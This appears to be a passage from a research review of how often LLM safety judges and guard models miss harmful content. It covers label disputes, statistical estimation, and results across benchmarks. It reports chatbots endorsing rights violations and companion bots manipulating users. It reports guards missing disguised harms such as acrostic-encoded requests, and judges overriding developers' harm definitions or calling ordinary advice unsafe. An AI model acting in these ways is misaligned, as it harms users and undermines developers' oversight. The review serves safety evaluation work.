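Published datasets contain many disputed labels. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train and test guard models, and changed 27.5% of the labels, moving 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The share of harmful prompts rose by only 2.9 percentage points, but the new labels would change which of a guard model's answers count as misses. Moves from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts,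 which disguise their intent, than among ordinary ones (18.7% against 7.0%).

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about replacing disputed human labels with a larger model's. Pairs of graduate students and three large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) rated the relative harmfulness of three small models' answers to 984 prompts. The researchers compared the rankings using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The large models' rankings scored 0.70 to 0.79 against each other but only 0.53 to 0.60 against the students'. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, also rated the answers to 85 of the prompts. Their rankings scored 0.66 against the students' and 0.44 to 0.57 against the models'.

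The students also called more answers harmful than the large models did. In the closest case, they marked 61% of one small model's answers as harmful, while Sonnet marked 56%. Current models may be closer to people, but agreement between two LLM judges is weak evidence that either is right. If one judge's labels are used as the reference, harms that both judges miss could go uncounted.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement, which a majority vote treats alike. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for instance by labelling a whole exchange when they were told to label only the response, and better training can fix that. The policy may be ambiguous and need rewriting, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some. Or annotators may have different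 values, and the developer has to decide how to account for them.

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and their explanations can be unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels to find which of 483 text features, such as a mention of ammunition, lead that annotator to mark a text unsafe. These models were more than 80% accurate on labels produced by LLMs.

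### When more than one label is reasonable

A single reader can also find two labels reasonable. An annotator who sees only the reply "Yes, you can double it" could fairly call it safe or harmful. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most annotation tasks force a choice, and people and judges may choose differently when both labels seem reasonable. If people choose "harmful" and the judge chooses "safe", the judge's label counts as a miss, even if both would accept either label.

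Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Suppose 100 people rate two outputs, each rater must pick one answer, and for each output 40 choose "harmful" and 60 choose "safe". All 60 who chose "safe" for the first output think it is the only reasonable answer, but 30 of the 60 who chose it for the second would also have accepted "harmful". So 40 people accept "harmful" for the first output and 70 for the second. A platform that removes anything most raters could reasonably call harmful should remove only the second, but the forced choices are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when more than one answer seems reasonable.

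The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The researchers asked each judge for both single answers and response sets, ten times per item. The human data contained only single answers, so they simulated the human response sets, varying how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They selected the best judge by various measures of agreement and tested how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was.

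Guerdan and colleagues report that in the final version, with nine commercial models, judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected on response sets. In an earlier, eight-model version of the toxicity task, the standard method ranked Mistral Small second from last, although that model's filtering decisions matched people's best. The human response sets are simulated, so these results show how much forced choices can worsen judge selection, but not how often real annotators find both answers reasonable.

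Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets, though these may take raters more effort. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small subset of items and estimate how one translates into the other. In their experiments, 100 items labeled both ways worked almost as well as complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, they suggest comparing the judge's whole distribution of answers with the human one instead of reducing each item to a majority label.

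A miss rate still requires a yes-or-no reference label for each output. With response sets, the team can choose what share of raters must accept "harmful" for an output to count as harmful, and report that threshold with the miss rate.

### Re-reading the apparent misses

Some apparent misses are labelling errors. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) re-read a selection of the mistakes that their 0.3-billion-parameter guard model made on five sets of user prompts. Some were real misses, such as a request for a blog post presenting anorexia as a healthy lifestyle. In others the "unsafe" label was debatable, as with a prompt asking how to "wipe out the competition and emerge victorious" and another asking for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number. In one of the five sets, every miss they examined was a personal account of injury or self-harm, which only some policies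 would count as unsafe.

Zaratiana and colleagues also found fragments such as "Yes, that is the one." Annotators had labelled these as unsafe after reading the whole dialogue, but the guard was given only the fragment. The researchers attribute these errors to the test, because nobody could classify the fragment alone. That is fair to the model, but the label may still be correct, and a system that checks one message at a time would miss the harm. Such cases therefore belong in the system's miss rate, even though they show little about the model's ability to recognise harm when it has the context.

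The paper does not count how many misses were debatable, and the people who re-read the misses had built the guard. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) do give counts in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, but for factual errors rather than harm. They planted a false claim in a set of source passages, had models answer questions from the altered passages, and had three LLM judges check the answers against the originals. Another model call, given the planted claim, supplied the reference labels. One person then reviewed 88 of the results.

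| Result under the automatic labels | Reviewed | Confirmed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | 9 | 6 |
| False alarm | 25 | 0 |
| Correct pass | 31 | 31 |
| Correct catch | 23 | 21 |

There were only nine apparent misses, so the share that were real could be anywhere from 35% to 88%. In 22 of the 25 apparent false alarms, the judge had found a real error other than the planted one. In a test with planted harms, a judge that finds a different real harm could likewise be counted as raising a false alarm if the labels record only whether it found the planted one.

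Selvam and Ghosh also reviewed cases where the judge and the label agreed, which many teams would skip. Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements discrepancy analysis. It gives biased estimates, and experts generally advise against it, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference. Re-reading only the apparent misses can lower the estimated miss rate but can't raise it. In the 1,000-output example, re-reading the 29 apparent misses would remove the 19 wrong labels and bring the estimate back from 42% to 20%. But when the annotators overlook the same 10 harms as the judge, there are no apparent misses to re-read, and the estimate stays at 0%.

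A team should therefore also re-read a random sample of the outputs that both the judge and the annotators passed. A sample of 31 is too small because, by the rule of three, finding no errors in it still allows an error rate of up to about 10%. Among 960 passed outputs, that could mean more than 90 missed harms.

### Using several readers

A majority vote is the usual remedy for careless labels, but it can miss subtle harms more often than a single annotator would. If each of three annotators independently has a 40% chance of noticing a harm, at least two of them will notice it only 35% of the time. Counting every output that any annotator marks as harmful raises this to 78%, but it also produces more false alarms. If each annotator independently mismarks 2% of the 950 harmless outputs, this rule will wrongly count about 56 of them as harmful, while a majority vote will wrongly count about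 one.

A team can get most of both benefits by having an adjudicator decide on every output that at least one annotator marked. If all 50 harms in the example were this hard to notice, the adjudicator would review about 95 outputs, 39 of them harmful. All three annotators would miss the other 11 or so harms. The annotators should work separately, and nobody should see the judge's verdict.

Experts may recognise dangerous medical advice that other annotators would accept, but they can still disagree, as Said and Sani's two experts did. Adjudication works better for mistakes than for differences in values, where it only replaces several opinions with one. The team should keep the individual labels, partly because the correction in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* requires a measure of agreement between several expert readings. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that researchers who combine several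 imperfect tests into a reference should leave out the test under evaluation, so a small judge should not contribute to the labels used to evaluate it.

Individual labels also let the team report the miss rate under two definitions. A strict definition counts only the outputs that every reader marked harmful, and a broad one counts those that any reader marked. In the sample of 1,050 pairs, 93 are harmful under the strict definition and 171 under the broad one. According to the published figures, the Gemini judge's miss rate is no more than 10% under the strict definition and between 13% and 19% under the broad one. The strict rate is harder to dispute, but it leaves out any harm that even one reader overlooked, so it probably understates how much subtle harm the judge misses.

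If no reference is good enough, the team can describe the result as agreement. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when a laboratory test has no accepted reference. The team would then report that the Gemini judge flagged 86% of the pairs that the first person marked harmful.

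### Estimating the harms that everyone missed

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, offers a way to estimate how many harms nobody found. A person reads the same outputs as the judge without seeing its verdicts. Suppose the judge finds 40 harms, the reader finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The judge caught 20 of the reader's 30, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of all harms, its 40 imply a total of 60:

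total = (found by judge × found by reader) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together they found 50 different harms out of an estimated 60, so both missed an estimated 10. The judge's estimated miss rate is 20/60, or 33%. The estimate is rough, because catching 20 out of 30 is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 49% to 81%, which puts the total between about 50 and 82.

The method assumes that the reader is equally likely to find a harm whether or not the judge found it. If the reader and the judge tend to miss the same harms, this assumption fails and the estimated total is too low. For example, if there were another 40 harms too subtle for either to notice, the three counts and the estimate of 60 would stay the same, but the true total would be 100 and the judge's true miss rate would be 60%. The estimate also omits leaks that no reader could detect from a single output.

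Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If 6 of the 30 outputs on the reader's list were harmless and the judge had rightly cleared them, the corrected total would be 40 × 24 / 20 = 48. Someone should therefore confirm the harms on both lists before doing the calculation.

Latent-class models extend the idea to several judges or readers and allow for false alarms as well as misses. They treat the true status of each output as unknown and estimate the prevalence and error rates that best fit the pattern of verdicts. Three raters can produce eight patterns of "safe" and "harmful", and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence, and each rater's recall and specificity.

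The basic model assumes that raters' errors are independent, meaning that when an output is truly harmful, a miss by one rater doesn't make a miss by another more likely. If two small judges tend to miss the same kind of subtle harm, and both pass an output that a human reader marks as harmful, the model may count the judges as right and the person as wrong. Atil and colleagues found that the large models agreed more with each other than with people, a pattern that could lead to this error.

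More elaborate versions allow for related errors, but the team has to specify how the errors are related. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity. So the team can't tell from a good fit which estimate of the miss rate is right.

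## How often do small judges miss harm that people see?

In published tests, the miss rates of LLM judges range from 1% to 94%. Few of the papers report a miss rate, but most report enough other figures to calculate one. The highest rates come from small general-purpose models judging explicit harm, which should be easier to spot than subtle harm.

### Small judges on explicit harm

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. Three of the judges were ordinary chat models, given a short prompt that described them as strict safety classifiers and asked whether the response actually complied with the harmful request, yes or no. The fourth was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that HarmBench's makers had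 trained for this task.

The paper doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, but dividing the number each chat model caught by its reported recall gives about 270 for all three models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, caught 47 with a recall of 0.174. With a total of 270, the published precision and accuracy also correspond to whole numbers of errors.

| Judge | Parameters | Caught, of 270 | Miss rate | Precision |
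|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 16 | 94% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 47 | 83% | 0.94 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 175 | 35% | 0.81 |
| HarmBench classifier | 13 billion | 263 | 3% | 0.84 |

Qwen2.5-3B was correct on 57% of these responses, while a judge that called everything safe would have been correct on 55%. Precision did not reveal the problem either, since Qwen2.5-7B was correct in 47 of the 50 cases it flagged.

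Size does not explain the ranking, since Phi-3.5-mini has about half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B but caught almost four times as many harmful responses. Training for the task seems to matter more. The HarmBench classifier had a miss rate of 3%, close to the 1.6% of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge in the SARSteer audit, which also dealt with answers to openly harmful requests. The classifier had an advantage on this dataset, which HarmBench's makers built to validate it.

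The figures for the chat models are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Gao did not tune the prompt and acknowledges that its wording may account for some of the misses. All four judges were also compressed to 4 bits to fit on one inexpensive graphics card. After compression, 98.7% of the trained classifier's verdicts matched the stored ones, but Gao reports no such check for the chat models. The results show that a small judge with an untuned prompt can miss nearly everything, even when the harm is explicit. The chat models date from 2024, however, so the results may not hold for current small models.

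### Violations that sound reasonable

The harms in *UDHRBench* are subtler. It put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots, and experts labelled the answers. When the chatbots endorsed a violation, they tended to justify it by appealing to efficiency, security or consent, and they rarely rejected the right outright. One question asked whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. ChatGPT said yes, citing the prisoner's autonomy, but under international law consent cannot justify such experiments.

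Three of the judges were low-cost commercial models of undisclosed size. When the prompt named the main human-rights principles, GPT-4o-mini missed 112 of 1,098 violations (10%), Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 198 (18%) and Grok 4.1 Fast missed 229 (21%). All three did far better on these polite violations than the chat models in Gao's test did on openly harmful answers.

The fourth judge, the 27-billion-parameter Fanar, missed 318 of the 428 violations on which it gave a verdict, or 74%. It gave no verdict on the other 670, mostly because its provider's safety filter rejected the text. In total, 61% of violations received no verdict, compared with 20% of acceptable answers. The miss rate would be 90% if a system delivered the unjudged answers to users and 29% if it blocked them.

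These rates also depend on which answers count as harmful. The main test left out answers that the experts labelled "partially aligned", which typically affirmed a right while supporting a policy that undermined it. The judges assessed 711 of these separately, and GPT-4o-mini called 38% of them acceptable. Counting all 711 as harmful would raise its miss rate from 10% to 21%, Gemini's from 18% to 29% and Grok's from 21% to 33%. Affirming a right while undermining it is a good example of subtle harm, so the higher rates may be more relevant.

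However, some of the "misses" are arguable. One question asked whether the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but had not acted on them. The experts marked "yes" as a violation, even with judicial oversight. Many thoughtful people would disagree, so a judge that passed this answer would not clearly have missed a harm. Most answers were labelled by only one expert. The two experts cross-checked 270 answers and agreed on 82%.

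### Companion chat

AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, confidant or romantic partner. A companion can manipulate or control a user over several turns without any single message looking alarming. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) generated such conversations by having one model play the user and another the companion. They tested guard models and general LLM judges on 857 excerpts, of which 528 ended in an unsafe reply. The judges saw the earlier conversation as well as the latest reply.

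The paper reports accuracy and F1, and together with the numbers of safe and unsafe excerpts these determine the error counts. Used with their standard policies, the guard models did badly:

- Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 408 of the 528 unsafe replies (77%).
- gpt-oss-safeguard-20B missed 338 (64%).
- Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 279 (53%).

Giving these guards a more relevant list of harms reduced misses for only one of them. When Liao and colleagues tested them with a policy covering 13 kinds of companion harm, the miss rate of gpt-oss-safeguard fell to 54%, but Llama-Guard's rose to 84% and Qwen3Guard's to 70%.

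General commercial models missed fewer unsafe replies. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 30 (6%), Claude Sonnet 5 missed 94 (18%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 153 (29%). But Luna also flagged 241 of the 329 safe excerpts (73%). A judge that flags nearly everything will miss very little, so Luna's 6% is weak evidence that it can tell safe replies from unsafe ones. The safe excerpts were difficult, though, because most came from conversations that went wrong, cut off one reply before the companion's first unsafe one.

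The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B on 16,846 excerpts from their own benchmark. The resulting model, CompanionGuard, missed 26% of the unsafe replies and flagged 27% of the safe excerpts. It had an advantage because its training data contained the same kind of generated conversation as the test set and was labelled in the same way.

These figures measure misses against labels from Claude Sonnet 5, so they are not strictly miss rates for harm that people see. The researchers chose that model because it agreed closely with human annotators (a kappa of 0.95). But when it labelled a conversation, it was checking for a particular harm that the conversation was designed to provoke. With the ordinary guard prompt, the same model passed 94 replies that it had earlier labelled unsafe. Some of the other judges' misses may also come from this difference between the two tasks.

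### Disguised requests

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven guard models on answers to Chinese-language requests. Most of the requests were disguised, for instance through role play, encoding or translation. The guards missed 36% to 77% of about 7,040 unsafe answers to disguised requests. All seven did especially badly when the first characters of successive lines spelled out the harmful message.

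Disguised harm differs from subtle harm because a message hidden in this way may be explicit once a reader knows where to look. The labels also follow a strict policy. For example, they count as unsafe a faithful translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. The guard with the lowest miss rate judged that translation safe, and many people would have done the same. Several large models produced the labels, and experts checked samples of them.

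### What larger judges miss

Large models, the obvious replacement for small judges that miss too much, can also miss harm. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) compared two large judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, with two experts who had labelled 400 responses to HarmBench requests. The judges performed similarly on clear harmful instructions, but GPT-4.1 more often passed rhetorically framed misinformation and persuasion. For this part of the comparison, the paper gives examples but no counts for each type of harm.

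The paper gives "false negative" figures of 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. These appear to be shares of all 400 responses, since each judge's agreements, misses and false alarms add up to 100%. On that reading, GPT-4.1 missed 24 harmful responses and Qwen missed 6. The paper doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, but we can estimate it. In the main results, GPT-4.1 flagged 69 of the same two chatbots' responses to the same 200 requests. If those are the verdicts the experts checked, 6 of the 69 were false alarms and 63 were correct. Adding GPT-4.1's 24 misses would give 87 harmful responses, of which GPT-4.1 missed about 28% and Qwen about 7%.

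On that estimate, Qwen2.5-72B missed 7% of harmful HarmBench responses, while the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter models in the same family missed 83% and 94% in Gao's test. The two tests used different prompts and responses, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone. GPT-4.1's result is also a reason not to assume that a large commercial model will catch whatever a small one misses.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, provide a test in which the harm is more implicit. They trained small models to decide whether a question about demographic groups calls for treating the groups differently. Training improved the decisions but made some of the explanations worse. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, a trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. DeepSeek-Chat,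 a large model, compared each explanation from before training with the one from after and judged whether the later one was more harmful.

Two researchers made the same comparison for 200 pairs. They found 102 cases in which the explanation had become more harmful, and the judge missed 20 of them (20%). In a typical miss, the explanation made a problematic premise seem normal by discussing it matter-of-factly, without openly harmful language. This is some of the most direct evidence that judges overlook implied harm. But Pan and colleagues do not say how many of the 82 cases the judge caught were also implicit. If most were, the judge may have missed implicit harm no more often than any other kind.

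The 20% is probably too low for the full test set. Half of the 200 pairs were drawn from those flagged by at least one of two LLM judges, but the audit flagged only about 27% of the full set. Weighting the two groups to match the full set gives a miss rate of nearly 40%. This figure is rough because the full audit used a toxicity classifier to screen the explanations before the judge saw them.

### A large judge that missed very little

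By contrast, the judge in *Remembering More, Risking More*, the large model Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed few unsafe responses. Its recall was 0.95 when the office agents responded without memory. When they could use their memories, it missed 2 of 177 unsafe responses, or 1%.

Some of these harms were hard to spot. In one example, an agent's memory held a summary of two colleagues' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. The reply looks helpful, and a reader would notice the problem only by knowing where the number came from.

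The judge had that information. It received the email, the reply and the memories the agent had retrieved, and its prompt defined each type of violation. The prompt template also has a slot for potential violations, which the two synthetic datasets list for each email, so the judge may sometimes have been told what to look for. Few judges in live use would get this much help.

The low miss rate came with many false alarms. The judge flagged 112 of the 678 safe responses that drew on memory, and only 61% of its flags were correct. In about half of its disagreements with the human annotator, the judge treated routine office work as a violation. In another fifth, it cited information that was not in the response.

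All six misses came from one of the three datasets, a simulated university registrar's office. There the judge missed 4 of the 26 unsafe responses written without memory (15%). In one case the agent confirmed a waiver it had no authority to approve. The judge passed that response but flagged the version written with memory, although both made the same promise. The overall result is still good evidence that an LLM judge can catch nearly all the harm a person sees when it has the relevant context, but it is not evidence about small judges.

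### The results together

The false-alarm column gives the share of harmless items that each judge flagged. A low miss rate means little without this figure. Judges labeled "large" have well over 30 billion parameters or come from a vendor's more capable tiers.

| Study | Judge | Size | Harm | Harmful items | Miss rate | 95% interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | Mostly explicit | 270 | 94% | 91–96% | 1% |
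| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | Mostly explicit | 270 | 83% | 78–87% | 1% |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | Mostly explicit | 270 | 35% | 30–41% | 13% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 13B | Mostly explicit | 270 | 3% | 1–5% | 16% |
| *UDHRBench* | GPT-4o-mini | Undisclosed, low-cost | Reasoned rights violations | 1,098 | 10% | 9–12% | 11% |
| *UDHRBench* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undisclosed, low-cost | Reasoned rights violations | 1,098 | 18% | 16–20% | 9% |
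| *UDHRBench* | Grok 4.1 Fast | Undisclosed, low-cost | Reasoned rights violations | 1,098 | 21% | 19–23% | 7% |
| *UDHRBench* | Fanar | 27B | Reasoned rights violations | 428 with a verdict | 74% | 70–78% | 1% |
| Liao and colleagues | Llama-Guard-3 | 8B | Companion chat (model labels) | 528 | 77% | 74–81% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | Companion chat (model labels) | 528 | 64% | 60–68% | 22% |
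| Liao and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | Companion chat (model labels) | 528 | 53% | 49–57% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | CompanionGuard | 8B | Companion chat (model labels) | 528 | 26% | 23–30% | 27% |
| Liao and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Undisclosed | Companion chat (model labels) | 528 | 29% | 25–33% | 36% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Undisclosed | Companion chat (model labels) | 528 | 6% | 4–8% | 73% |
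| Yang and colleagues | Seven guard models | 8B to 12B where stated | Disguised requests (mostly model labels) | About 7,040 | 36–77% | About ±1 point each | 3–69% |
| Panda and Rai | GPT-4.1 | Large | Explicit, some rhetorical | About 87 (estimate) | 28% | 19–38% | 2% |
| Panda and Rai | Qwen2.5-72B | Large, 72B | Explicit, some rhetorical | About 87 (estimate) | 7% | 3–14% | 4% |
| Pan and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat | Large | Explanations that became more harmful | 102 | 20%, unweighted | 13–28% | 15% |
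| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Large | Office agents, no memory | 83 | 5% | 2–12% | 5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Large | Office agents, with memory | 177 | 1% | 0.3–4% | 17% |

These are Wilson intervals. The true uncertainty is wider, because some labels are wrong and many items are related. For example, some items are four chatbots' answers to one question, or 21 disguised versions of one request.

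Miss rates for different judges on the same items range from 3% to 94% in Gao's test and from 6% to 77% in the companion conversations, so a team can't apply a published miss rate to small judges in general. Judges also don't consistently miss subtle harm more often than explicit harm. Some of the worst results are for explicit harm, and GPT-4o-mini did fairly well on reasoned rights violations.

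### Does subtlety itself raise the miss rate?

None of these studies varies only the subtlety of the harm. To do that, researchers could write the same harmful advice in two versions, one explicit and one implied, have people confirm that both are harmful, and give both to the same judge with the same prompt. A few comparisons come close, but in each, something other than subtlety could explain the result.

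In *UDHRBench*, GPT-4o-mini flagged 90% of the clear violations but only 62% of the partially aligned answers. The partially aligned answers are subtler but also less harmful, so a good judge might flag fewer of them.

Liao and colleagues found that Llama-Guard, with the companion policy, had an F1 score of 41% for hate speech and zero for manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user. A flag counts as correct only if the guard names the right category, so a manipulative reply that it flagged as something else would still count against it. The zeros may therefore overstate how often the guard failed to recognise subtle harm.

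In the Chinese benchmark, plain requests produced only 39 unsafe answers, too few to compare usefully with the 7,040 from disguised requests. The two sets also contain different proportions of questions and statements.

Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in two studies with human labels. It missed about 13% of the harmful responses in Said and Sani's test and 18% of the violations in *UDHRBench*. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be chance, because the interval for the first figure runs from 9% to 19%. The two studies also used different prompts and definitions of harm.

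A proper test doesn't need to be very large. If a judge missed 10% of open harms and 20% of implied ones, about 200 examples of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing an open and an implied version of each item would probably reduce that number.

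## Why do judges miss subtle harm, and what reduces the misses?

Judges miss harm for at least four reasons. A judge may detect a problem but have no way to act on it, receive too little of the conversation, score nearly everything highly, or apply a definition of harm other than the one in its instructions. Phrasing can also lower recall. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) reports a test of robot instructions in which people recognised the harmful purpose in 82% of requests that only implied it, while three guard models flagged at most 6%.

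### Problems that the judge notices but doesn't flag

Zhang and colleagues studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic check caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed in one batch. The agent's judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. It had no category for problems with the state of the order, such as an unrequested item in the basket or a mishandled confirmation. In a set of 220 conversations, 114 of the judge's notes about suspected bugs described such problems, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

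Better categories alone would not have changed the outcome, because a conversation failed the check only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, 121 failed, all because the agent gave no response. The check passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note about quality.

Most of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers identified were quality defects rather than harms, and only 2 were about safety. In one test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through an order, then asks the agent to confirm the order. An agent that complies without checking the basket for dairy could make someone ill, but the judge classified this case under brand voice too.

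The notes don't prove that the judge could have caught the defects, either. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes with a keyword search and don't say how many described real defects. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, while two annotators who read a sample of 80 found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). Failing every conversation with a note would probably have caused many false alarms.

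Judges of harmful content sometimes make a similar error, describing a safety problem but still labelling the answer safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate chatbot answers on safety and five other criteria, including helpfulness and warnings. The researchers read the explanations of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found several such cases, with the problem described under another criterion. Gemini was also better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing omissions. It labelled one English answer safe despite a missing warning, but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe because of the same omission.

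### Harm that lies between turns

*EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, includes a simulated older adult who mentions childhood abuse in the first message and soon changes the subject. One chatbot followed the user's lead. Another brought the abuse up again four turns later, named the user's father and linked the abuse to the present. It is clear from the whole conversation that the user had closed the topic, but that reply might look attentive on its own. A judge that read the whole transcript scored the two chatbots five points apart.

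Zhang and colleagues argue that their judge did worse the more context it needed to spot a defect. They rate its chance of catching a reply in the wrong language as "medium", and its chance of catching some defects that depend on the whole session as close to zero. In one such case, the customer says "just confirm my order" after two questions about caffeine, and the agent has to work out which earlier proposal the customer means. But these ratings are rough judgements, and the notes suggest that the judge often noticed problems with the order. The ordering agent is therefore weaker evidence about missing context than about missing categories.

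### Lenient scoring

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) studied how well judges grade the psychological safety of chatbots. They generated 3,000 chatbot replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Judges scored each reply from 0 to 5 on six metrics, including empathy, crisis handling, safe advice and healthy boundaries. A score below a set cutoff on a safety metric counted as a failure. The main judges were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all commercial models.

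The Keemans then gave the same prompt to seven open models. Three often failed to return a readable verdict. Llama 3.1 8B returned one for 22% of replies, Mistral Nemo for 47% and Gemma 2 9B for 56%. Three others returned readable verdicts but scored nearly everything 4 or 5. Qwen3-14B caught 2% of the failures, while Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the best judge in *SLMJury*, caught none. The commercial judges' average score determined which replies counted as failures, so these percentages measure agreement with other models, not with people.

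A lenient judge can miss many failures when a cutoff decides what counts as one. If a reply fails on boundaries only when it scores below 2, a judge that never scores below 4 will miss every failure. In one conversation, a chatbot encouraged a user to depend on it by telling them they were "never a burden". The commercial judges gave the reply 0 or 1 for boundaries, while Qwen3-14B gave it 5.

The Keemans attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness, and argue that the open models lack the habit of criticism more than the ability. One of their results casts some doubt on that explanation. A judge that was merely generous would still score worse replies lower, but Qwen3-14B's overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the commercial judges' average. This could be partly because scores bunched near the top, but the model may also have been unable to tell good replies from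 bad ones.

Some commercial judges were lenient too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave failing marks for crisis handling to 9.7% of replies, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 30.8%. Gemini also scored replies from Google's model almost one point higher than the other two judges did. In one conversation, the user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the chatbot responded warmly but did not offer resources or seek help. Gemini gave this reply full marks for crisis handling and empathy.

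The three judges' average score for crisis handling was above 3, so the reply passed, even though averaging is a common way to reduce individual errors. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the judges share. For example, the commercial judges tended to give warm but hollow replies a 4 or 5 for empathy, where a psychologist gave a 1 or 2.

The judges did better at the simpler task of recognising that a user was in crisis. The psychologist marked a crisis in about 12 of 173 cases, and each commercial judge missed two or three of those.

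### Fixed ideas of harm

Developers often write their own definition of harm into the judge's prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow such a definition. The judges included open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and three guard models with 8 to 20 billion. They mostly classified user requests, though the researchers report a similar pattern for model responses.

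One altered definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm. On 779 prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when more than 15% should have changed. Removing the definition made almost no difference to their accuracy.

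The judges could follow unusual instructions when these didn't conflict with what they had learned about safety. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most classified every example correctly. But when the texts were harmful in the ordinary sense and counted as safe under the sports rule, the Claude models and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong.

A team that adds implied prejudice or emotional manipulation to its definition therefore can't assume that the judge will apply the new rule. Alloula and colleagues did not test those additions, and their changes concerned familiar categories, where a judge's learned views are probably strongest. Liao and colleagues ran a more relevant test on companion chatbots, in which a policy written for that setting reduced misses for only one of three guard models.

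Judges also differ in what they have learned to call harmful. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test, the six judges agreed moderately well on whether answers about violence and other overt harms were safe. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed no more than they would by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The test had no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right.

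Judges changed their verdicts more readily on unfamiliar material. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts involving slang or events from after July 2024, and gave the judges a short explanation of each new term. The explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Similar explanations of regional terms in the four-language set did not consistently help, probably because the terms were already familiar to most of the judges.

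### Rewriting the rubric

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories to the rubric and letting a low score fail the conversation. They have not tested this. They predict that new categories would put more notes under the right heading but catch few additional defects that span several turns.

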